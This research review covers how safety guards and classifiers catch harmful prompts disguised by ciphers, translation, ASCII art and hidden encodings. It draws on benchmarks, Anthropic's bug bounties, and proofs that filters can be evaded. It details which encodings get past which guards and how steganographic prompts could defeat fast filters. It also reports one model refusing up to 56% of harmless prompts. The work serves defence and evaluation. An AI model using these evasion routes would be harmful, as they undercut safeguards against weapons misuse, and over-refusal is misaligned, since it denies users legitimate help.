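On plain prompts, general models no longer had the advantage they had in 2025. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The difference in detection could be due to chance. The specialised systems tested on plain prompts in 2025 were mostly different ones, so these results do not show that guards had improved.

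BELLS-O tested only 19 of its 33 systems on the attacks: 14 general models and 5 detectors built to recognise attacks. It did not test guards that classify harm, such as Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4, on them, so it has no results for such guards on encoded text.

All five detectors did better on the forum collection than on the newly built attacks. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of the forum prompts but only about 18% of the new attacks, while GPT-5.2 caught 84% of each. Earlier exposure to the forum prompts may be one reason for Prompt Guard 2's gap, but the new set also contains encodings and other attacks that it handles badly. On new prompts that use role play and psychological pressure, Prompt Guard 2 caught 68.9% of the harmful ones but also flagged 62% of the harmless ones. The forum set can't measure such false alarms because it has no harmless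 prompts.

### The encoded prompts in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues encoded 620 harmful prompts, and 100 harmless ones as a control, using one encoding per prompt, such as Base64, ROT13 or leetspeak. They also turned the same prompts into ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. The table shows the results for 12 of the 19 systems.

| System | Encoded harmful flagged | Encoded harmless flagged | Harm gap, encoded | Harm gap, ASCII art |
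|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.3% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.8% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.4% | 27% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5% | 92% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Lakera Guard | 75.0% | 58% | 0.17 | −0.01 |
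| LLM Guard | 54.7% | 43% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| PIGuard | 79.5% | 79% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b almost always distinguished harmful encoded prompts from harmless ones in BELLS-O, with harm gaps above 0.9. No guard in the Joint Research Centre study had a harm gap above 0.28 on any cipher. The results are only roughly comparable because the BELLS-O encodings include leetspeak, which is easier to read than a cipher. But leetspeak alone can't explain gaps above 0.9, which suggest that a capable general model can serve as a guard for common encodings.

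The two Claude Sonnet models have the highest catch rates in the table but also flagged most of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the harmless prompts in plain text, so the encoding must have changed the outcome. Waibl and colleagues count a request that the provider blocks as flagged, so Anthropic's own filters may account for some of these flags.

General ability does not explain all the differences either. GPT-5-nano caught 93.6% of the harmful encoded prompts, while the larger GPT-5-mini caught 29%. Each figure is an average over several encodings, so GPT-5-mini could have caught some prompts in every encoding, or nearly all of those in one or two and hardly any in the others.

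The same family of attacks includes translation into low-resource languages. The median general model caught 80.2% of the translated harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, while the median detector caught 16.6% of the harmful prompts. When the request was inside a structured format such as XML, the median general model caught 96.2% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 43.5% of the harmless ones.

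No system reliably distinguished harmful from harmless prompts written in ASCII art, and none had a harm gap above about 0.20. LLM Guard flagged all of these prompts and PIGuard nearly all, whether harmful or not. GPT-5.2's gap was 0.12, compared with 0.94 when the same requests were encoded in other ways. It missed 88% of the harmful ASCII art prompts, which its results on Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak gave no reason to expect. The danger depends on whether the generator can read ASCII art, which BELLS-O does not test.

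## What developers and outside testers report about filters in use

Companies that run guards can measure things outside researchers can't, such as how often a filter blocks ordinary customers. They also choose which languages and encodings appear in their published results. Alibaba says its Qwen3Guard models support 119 languages, but its technical report gives scores for only about 40 and includes no test on encoded text. Anthropic trains its filters to block ciphers whatever they contain, and it has offered hundreds of people money to find ways past the filters.

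### Qwen3Guard and its two settings

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. A text is controversial if one operator might allow it and another might block it. Controversial text counts as unsafe in the strict setting and safe in the loose setting.

The guards were trained on 1.19 million labelled examples, almost half of them in Chinese or English and most of the rest in 11 other languages. For the remaining languages, the guards depend largely on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. The table shows the F1 scores the Qwen team measured on prompts from RTP-LX, the hand-translated set of toxic text.

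| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming, strict | 92.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
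| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |

Qwen3Guard 8B scores lower in the 30 other languages than in English, by 8 points in the strict setting and 31 points in the loose setting, which lets "controversial" text through. Outside English, the guard evidently labels more of the harmful text "controversial" instead of "unsafe", so operators who use the loose setting lose much more protection in those languages. The loose setting is still a reasonable choice based on English evidence, because its F1 on ToxicChat's real user prompts is 82.8, compared with 68.9 for the strict setting.

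The report's headline averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever setting, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. This gives Qwen3Guard 8B an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen. If the setting stays the same throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard-Qwen's average. An operator has to choose a setting without knowing the correct labels, so the lower figures are more realistic.

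Qwen3Guard 8B leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 17 points over three sets of Chinese prompts. The Qwen team made one of those sets itself, on politically sensitive topics, and without it the lead is 5 points.

The streaming version checks prompts and also labels a reply while the generator is still writing it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. The Qwen team puts the average loss from streaming at about two points, but the largest model loses more than ten points on the Chinese RTP-LX prompts, and the smallest falls from 72.2 to 61.5 in the 30 other languages. An operator who needs streaming can't assume that the better-known scores apply.

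The multilingual results are all F1 scores, with no separate false alarm rates. The Qwen team acknowledges that users might get past the guard by obfuscating a request, but its tests include no ciphers or other encodings. In TRACE, an independent test, Qwen3Guard 8B did worse on encoded prompts than a program that flags everything would have.

### Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's open models

Meta's Llama Guard 4 averages 41.7 on RTP-LX across 40 languages, lower than its predecessor's 46.6. Many of the toxic remarks in RTP-LX may fall outside the categories that Llama Guard covers. Weak language skills are probably not the main reason for the lower score, because the model scores higher in Arabic and Japanese than in English.

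Language seems to affect how well guards check replies. Across the 17 languages of PolyGuard's response test, Llama Guard 4 averages 53.4, compared with 66.4 in English. Llama Guard 3 averages 65.8, against 69.7 in English. These figures come from a competitor, but a general bias against Meta's guards would not explain why Llama Guard 4's score drops so much more than Llama Guard 3's.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard that reads an operator's policy, on its general-purpose gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports those models' results by language on exam questions that professionals translated into 14 languages. When the smaller model reasons at length, it answers 76.3% of the questions correctly in Arabic and 80.5% in Italian. With little reasoning, its scores fall to 65.6% and 73.6%, so the gap nearly doubles. The exam tests knowledge and doesn't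 measure guard accuracy. But if guards show the same pattern, operators who shorten the reasoning to save time will lose the most accuracy in the languages where the model is already weakest.

Researchers also use gpt-oss-safeguard to measure the safety of other models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the larger version judged replies in up to 60 languages, so the results could be distorted by any language it judges less accurately. By its judgments, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of harmful prompts. But gpt-oss-20b also refused between 32% and 45% of harmless prompts, and 56% when they were placed inside attack templates.

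### How Anthropic's filters treat ciphers

Anthropic's filters have the narrower purpose of stopping its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with written lists of forbidden and permitted topics, which they call a constitution. A language model wrote requests and replies on both kinds of topic. The team then translated, reworded or disguised many of these examples and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

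The prompt classifier's instructions are to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, "regardless of the actual content", and any conversation too scrambled to understand. In effect, this is a policy of blocking all encoded text, whether or not the classifier can decode it. A student who asks for help with a classroom cipher would presumably be flagged, as would someone hiding a request about nerve gas. The rule also covers teaching the chatbot "a new language", so it might catch a user who explains an invented or little-documented one.

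A low miss rate on ciphers would therefore not be evidence that the classifier recognises harm. The rule could still help against an unanticipated encoding if the classifier detects text it can't interpret. It may not, since several guards in the Joint Research Centre study labelled all Morse code harmless.

The paper's automated tests address unfamiliar attacks more directly. Sharma and colleagues built a set of attack prompts using many methods, including ciphers and translation. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a version of Claude without safety training, which removed encodings that model couldn't read. They then set aside 5,681 prompts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these prompts without the classifiers and 95% with them.

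The 95% is an average over all the methods, so the rate for a particular cipher or language could be much lower. The average may also be somewhat too high, because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most prompts in its attack dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. The team also found that classifiers generally became more robust as it trained them on more kinds of transformation, which is more useful than the 95% figure for predicting performance on new encodings. Larger prompt classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks.

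Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms on several kinds of harmless text. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations. They blocked a further 3.4% of users' everyday chemistry questions and flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions. None of these sets covers encoded text separately, where the rule on ciphers should produce many more false alarms.

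### What the bug bounties found

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find faults in a product, on an early version of the classifiers. It invited 405 people, including academics and experienced testers, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

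None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all of their reports. But this version of the filter refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. Some of its resistance must have come from that strictness.

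*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounties for breaking filters that refuse far fewer requests. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a single attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Filter | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
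| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Participants found four attacks on the separate classifiers that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. The questions and other details differed from the first bounty, but the results suggest that the filter became easier to get past once it refused less.

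Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a filter that reads the prompt and reply together, because some disguised replies make sense only alongside the prompt. The change seems to have halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but only two were found in the new filter, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

The two-classifier arrangement in the last row saves money because a small model checks everything and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one, which makes the final decision. However, an encoded message that gets past the small model never reaches the larger one, even if the larger one would have caught it.

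In Anthropic's final system, a probe on the generator's own activations runs the first check. This should help with encodings that the generator can read but a small classifier can't, although the test of CIFR's probe on unfamiliar ciphers shows that it may not always work. The system flags 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

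### Bounties compared with fixed test sets

A bounty lets attackers invent new methods, combine them and change their approach whenever the filter blocks them, which a fixed test set does not. Participants in Anthropic's bounty tried encodings among many other methods, but Sharma and colleagues do not list encodings among the main strategies behind the strongest reports. This is some evidence, though weak, that common encodings did not easily get past this filter.

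A bounty also tests the whole system. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Running the classifier on labelled prompts would not have revealed the error. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

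A bounty can't provide a miss rate for each encoding, because participants try whatever they expect to work rather than testing every method equally often. The choice of questions also affects the result. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions at half detail, while only four contained answers to the hardest. Participants had little reason to look for more detail once they had enough to be paid.

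The absence of a successful attack is also hard to interpret. No bounty participant found an attack that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions in full detail. Expert testers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for it, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

A disguise that gets a request past a filter can also confuse the generator, which makes the attack less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in plain text, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguise both the request and the reply. Guard benchmarks count such attacks as equal failures, however much accuracy falls. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

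### A comparison made in partnership with Nvidia

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares guards from several developers. The company partnered with Nvidia, whose Nemotron guards are among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

The comparison uses 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. XSTest was designed to reveal false alarms and mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. All three datasets are entirely or almost entirely in English, and none tests encoded text. The main score is the average of the three F1 scores, so the 450 XSTest prompts determine a third of it.

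Artificial Analysis reports separately how much harmful text each guard caught and how much harmless text it allowed, so a guard that flags everything is easy to spot. It also measures speed. Its priorities for future tests are AI agents, images and sound, policies that operators can change, and cost, but not other languages or encodings.

Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy for guards that read one. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard lists harms such as weapons, fraud and malware but has no instruction about text the guard can't understand, while Anthropic's instructions require the classifier to flag such text. Adding a similar instruction could greatly change a guard's results on encoded text, so any future test of these guards on ciphers would need to publish the policy along with the scores.

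### Weapons and cyber risks in other languages

Tests for the most dangerous kinds of help are even more concentrated in English than general safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, describes this problem in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief gives no results for individual companies, but the Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

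The Forum also says it is unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because of the model, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Sharma and colleagues did this for a sample of prompts from their first bounty. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The same breakdown for each language would show which part of the system was failing.

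Severity ratings in a translated test can also be wrong, because how severe an answer is depends on local conditions. Information that poses little risk in one country may help an attacker in another where dangerous biological materials are easier to obtain. A good test needs native speakers who are also weapons or security experts, and there are few of them. Export laws can limit who may read the questions, and sending them to a translation service could leak them.

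The Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages and a minimum standard for languages with little text, since nobody can test every language in depth. Attack tests should cover a wider range, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any ordinary customers use. The Forum also advises testers to combine languages, scripts, dialects and technical jargon, and to publish results for each language and script instead of a single score.

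A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The exercise scored the models' replies, so the results can't show whether a filter or the model's own training had failed. Human annotators made the final decision on each reply, and their disagreement with an automated judge was greatest in Japanese and Telugu.

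## How much a finite set of encodings can prove

A letter-substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet according to a fixed table. There are 26 choices for "a", then 25 for "b", and so on, which makes 26 factorial, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible ciphers. One of them leaves the text unchanged, and 25 are the Caesar shifts. A computer that tried a billion ciphers per second would need about 13 billion years to try them all.

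All of these ciphers belong to a single family. Anyone can invent a new rule or combine two old ones, so nobody has a complete list of families. Every test of a guard on encoded text therefore covers only a sample of encodings, and how much it proves depends on how its designers chose that sample.

### Drawing families at random

Suppose a tester could draw cipher families at random from everything an attacker might use, and a guard fails on a share p of them. The tester decides beforehand what counts as failing, such as a harm gap below 0.5. The chance that k random families include no failure is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

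p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If the guard failed on a larger share than this, a test of k families would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Families tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the share of families where the guard fails |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Joint Research Centre study used three ciphers, and a guard that passed all three could still fail on more than half of all families. The OMNIGuard test used 20, but 14 of them are Caesar shifts, so they represent only about seven families. A perfect score would therefore give an upper bound of 35% on the share of families the guard fails on, compared with 14% if all 20 ciphers were from different families.

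Adding more prompts in the same ciphers does little to show how a guard handles ciphers in general, because prompts in the same cipher tend to succeed or fail together. In the Joint Research Centre study, Llama Guard 3 1B missed 86% of harmful prompts in ROT13, 30% in Morse code and none in Unicode numbers. The average miss rate is 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 44% if the 300 prompts are treated as independent. But for estimating the miss rate on ciphers in general, the sample size is three, and the interval runs from 0% to 100%. A thousand more ROT13 prompts would make the ROT13 figure more precise but barely narrow that interval.

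The bound also assumes that the encodings are drawn at random, which is not true of any guard test. Designers choose encodings they have heard of, and if guards do worse on less familiar ones, the true share of failures could exceed the bound.

Attackers don't draw families at random either, since they look for whatever works. Even if they did, an attacker who tried 20 families against a guard that fails on 14% of them would have a 95% chance of finding a failure, by the same formula. So passing a test of 20 families cannot rule out a failure rate at which at least one of 20 random attempts would very likely get through.

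*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in terms of computation. One prompt that gets past a defence is enough to show that the defence can fail. The paper proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given list of defences includes one that no prompt gets past. A "no" answer therefore has a short proof (one successful prompt for each defence), but most computer scientists believe that "yes" answers to such problems have no short proof in general. This is a worst-case result, so a particular defence may be easier to verify.

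### What generators can decode

There are more possible encodings than dangerous ones, because an encoding matters only if the generator can read a request or write an answer in it, and language models can't handle most ciphers without help.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover the originals. The prompt included one worked example of each method. The table shows how often three of the models recovered a text exactly. It omits two modern encryption schemes on which every model scored close to zero.

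| Method | Possible keys | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 25 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 1 | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse code | 1 | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon (five As and Bs per letter) | 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters reordered in a zigzag) | Fewer than the text has letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (shifts that follow a nine-letter keyword) | 5 × 10¹² | 3% | 3% | 3% |
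| Playfair (pairs of letters replaced using a grid) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of keys is a poor guide to difficulty. Bacon's cipher has one fixed table, like Morse code, yet all the models failed on it. Maskey and colleagues suggest that it is rare in training data, and point out that it makes a text almost eight times as long in tokens. Morse code makes a text almost seven times as long, so familiarity probably matters more than length.

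Mistral 7B, which is about the size of many guards, recovered no more than 3% of texts with any method. A guard built on a similar model would have little chance of reading a Caesar cipher that GPT-4o could read.

Newer models have replaced all seven tested, so the scores no longer measure what current generators can read. Maskey and colleagues conclude that language models decode only what appeared in their training data, but their own results cast some doubt on this. The reasoning model o4-mini did far better than GPT-4o on Atbash, which they take as a sign that reasoning helps with less familiar substitutions.

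Exact recovery is also a strict standard. GPT-4o-mini turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" but got the rest of the sentence right. A generator that made a similar error when decoding a harmful request might still understand and answer it.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability to read encoded text. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models to decrypt harmful requests without carrying them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful requests. Testers should therefore use harmless text to find out which encodings a generator can read.

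### Recognising an unnamed encoding

A system that decodes text before classifying it must first recognise the encoding. In the nine-method study, GPT-4o's F1 for naming the encoding method was 0.43 without examples and 0.69 with one example of each method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.37 and 0.66.

File names and other metadata can make AI systems look better at identifying ciphers than they are. In *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) gave three AI systems files encrypted in one of seven ways. The systems identified the method 71.7% of the time when they had the metadata and 30.8% of the time when they had only the contents, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A conventional classifier trained on simple features of the files reached 69.2%, so the contents did hold usable clues.

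These files were encrypted with modern methods, and no chatbot could read them without a key, so the percentages don't apply to Base64 or Morse code. But the same problem can arise in guard tests where the encoding is named in the prompt. A guard that handles those prompts well may do worse when the encoding isn't named.

### Languages made with a cipher

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on ciphers it could not have seen before. They replaced the letters of text in ten languages, including Hindi, French and Turkish, using a random table for each language. They then presented each result to the model as a newly discovered language and asked for translations.

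Given only text in the invented language, GPT-5.1 produced unrelated sentences. Word lists, sample translations and grammar notes helped it translate into English, but 88% of these translations still got the worst possible score on an automated count of errors. When it translated from English into the invented language, 99% got the worst score. The model found it easier to read an unfamiliar encoding than to write one, which suggests that a generator may understand an encoded request but have to answer in plain text, which a guard can read.

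Bafna and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to break the cipher on 150 texts in five of the languages. They told it to guess the underlying language, work out the cipher, decode the text and translate it. It consistently guessed English for four of the five languages. Its decoded text scored below 5 out of 100 for overlap with the original, which is close to random.

Most of the 26 factorial substitutions were therefore unreadable to GPT-5.1, at least for text in these languages and without the key. Stronger models have appeared since, and the study did not test prompts that included the full letter table. A user can also teach a generator a cipher by fine-tuning it, as in the CIFR benchmark. A generator can read far fewer encodings than exist, but which ones it can read depends on the model and on what the user provides.

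### Learning a whole family from some of its keys

A guard doesn't need to be trained on every key in a cipher family if it can learn the rule behind them. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a model to solve newspaper-style cryptograms, which are English quotations in a letter-substitution cipher with the spaces and punctuation left in place. The model has 85 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of Llama Guard 3 8B. It receives only the enciphered text and has to work out which letter each one stands for.

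Shen and Smith varied the number of ciphers in the training data from 10 to 10,000, keeping the total number of training examples the same, and tested the model on random new ciphers. The model solved the new ciphers with high accuracy after training on 1,500 ciphers but not after training on 1,000, even though 1,500 is fewer than one in 10²³ of all possible cipher tables.

The models that failed on new ciphers still did well on their training ciphers, and learned them faster than the model that succeeded. They had apparently memorised the tables. Good results on training ciphers are therefore weak evidence of performance on new ones, and a developer who stopped at 1,000 ciphers might wrongly conclude that the family was impossible to learn.

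Shen and Smith found that the model's early layers mostly tracked how often each letter occurs, while later layers formed words. The fully trained model still often made five or more errors in texts of under 30 characters, where several different tables can produce plausible English. At about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one wrong letter. The harmful prompts in JailbreakBench average 86 characters, so a similar decoder could probably read many of them, though they differ in style from the quotations this model was trained on.

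DecipherGuard tries the Caesar shifts one at a time, which would be infeasible with 26 factorial substitution tables. ALICE would be fast enough, since it solves 1,000 ciphers of 300 letters each in 0.025 seconds on one modern processor. Shen and Smith did not connect ALICE to a guard, so whether the combination would catch harmful requests is untested.

ALICE's success is evidence only about new keys. Its design forces every occurrence of a symbol to stand for the same letter, as in simple substitution. In a Vigenère cipher the table changes from letter to letter, so no amount of training on substitution ciphers would let this model solve one. A more flexible model might do better, but ALICE's success is no reason to expect that.

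Testers can draw keys at random by having a program shuffle the alphabet, so the upper bound from the start of this section applies properly. If a guard passes on 299 random keys, it probably fails on no more than 1% of the family. But 1% is still 4 × 10²⁴ ciphers, and an attacker needs only one that the generator can read.

### When a filter must allow everything or nothing

Some researchers have tried to prove what filters can and can't do, instead of testing them one encoding at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that checks a generator's output for forbidden meaning. They made two assumptions:

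- The generator can apply any reversible rule that the user describes to its own answer.
- If a text is forbidden, so is every encoded version of it that the user can decode.

They proved that a filter which doesn't know what the user can decode must then allow everything or forbid everything.

For the proof, suppose the filter allows some texts and forbids others. Some reversible rule turns a forbidden text into an allowed one, such as "Water the plants". The generator may have produced that sentence by encoding the forbidden text, and the user may know how to decode it, so the filter has to forbid the sentence as well. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed text.

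This result rules out a filter that is always right, but it sets no minimum miss rate, and developers don't claim that real guards are always right. The first assumption is also too strong for most language models, which make mistakes even with simple ciphers. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a model with access to a code interpreter can apply such rules exactly.

A bigger gap between the proof and real attacks is that it's hard to write a rule that turns a particular answer into "Water the plants" without already knowing the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would need a rule that works for any answer, such as encryption. The output would then usually look scrambled, and an operator could block it without understanding it.

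A filter that also sees the prompt might find the rule there, but it would still have to work out what the rule does. Glukhov and colleagues connect this to Rice's theorem, which says that no single method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they argue that the problem is still hard in practice, as malware detection shows. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem and using access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

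### Messages that look like ordinary text

Blocking everything that looks scrambled would still let some hidden messages through. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an encoded prompt can look just like an innocent one to any filter that runs much faster than the generator.

The construction relies on language models choosing each word partly at random. An attacker can replace the random numbers behind those choices with an encrypted message, which looks equally random. The resulting prompt reads like normal text, but a specially built generator recovers the numbers from it, decrypts the message and carries out the request.

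To get the key, the generator has to solve a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps and that extra processors can't speed up. One such puzzle is to find:

r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The person who made n by multiplying two large prime numbers can use a shortcut, but cryptographers believe everyone else has to do all t squarings in order. With a suitable t, the generator has time to finish the squarings and the filter doesn't.

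The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter lets most of them through. The filter's developers may send the generator test prompts, but the filter can't inspect the generator's internals when in use. Under these conditions, any fast filter has a harm gap of practically zero on the attacker's prompts. If the generator shares a secret key with the attacker, even filters more powerful than the generator fail, as long as they can't break the encryption.

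Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that check replies. For any generator, there is another generator and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the generator. The result matters most for replies whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan, and less for those that anyone would recognise as harmful once decoded.

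### How far the proofs apply to real guards

Ball and colleagues prove that some generators can't be protected by a fast prompt filter, but not that today's chatbots are among them. The generator in their theorem recovers random numbers from a prompt and solves puzzles with them, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do. They acknowledge that this generator may be "contrived", but argue that such results can still be early warnings. They cite a seemingly artificial flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used to take more than $60 million in 2016.

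The assumption about speed is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as working under tight limits on time and computing power, while the generator can reason at length. However, guards that fail on Morse code can be defeated without a time-lock puzzle. Their measured failures come from much simpler gaps in their ability to read encoded text, which a better decoder or a larger guard could close.

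An operator could avoid the theorem's main assumption by using a guard as capable as the generator, though this would mean running two large models for every message. The best general models in BELLS-O distinguished harmful from harmless text in common encodings. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a guard could use it as the chatbot instead, but an operator may have reasons to keep both.

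The proof also does not rule out filters that use the generator's internal activations, as the probe in Anthropic's final system does. The generator has to decode a hidden message before acting on it, so a probe could check for harm after the generator has done the slow decoding. The probe could still miss the harm, as CIFR's probe often did on unfamiliar ciphers when trained only on plain text.
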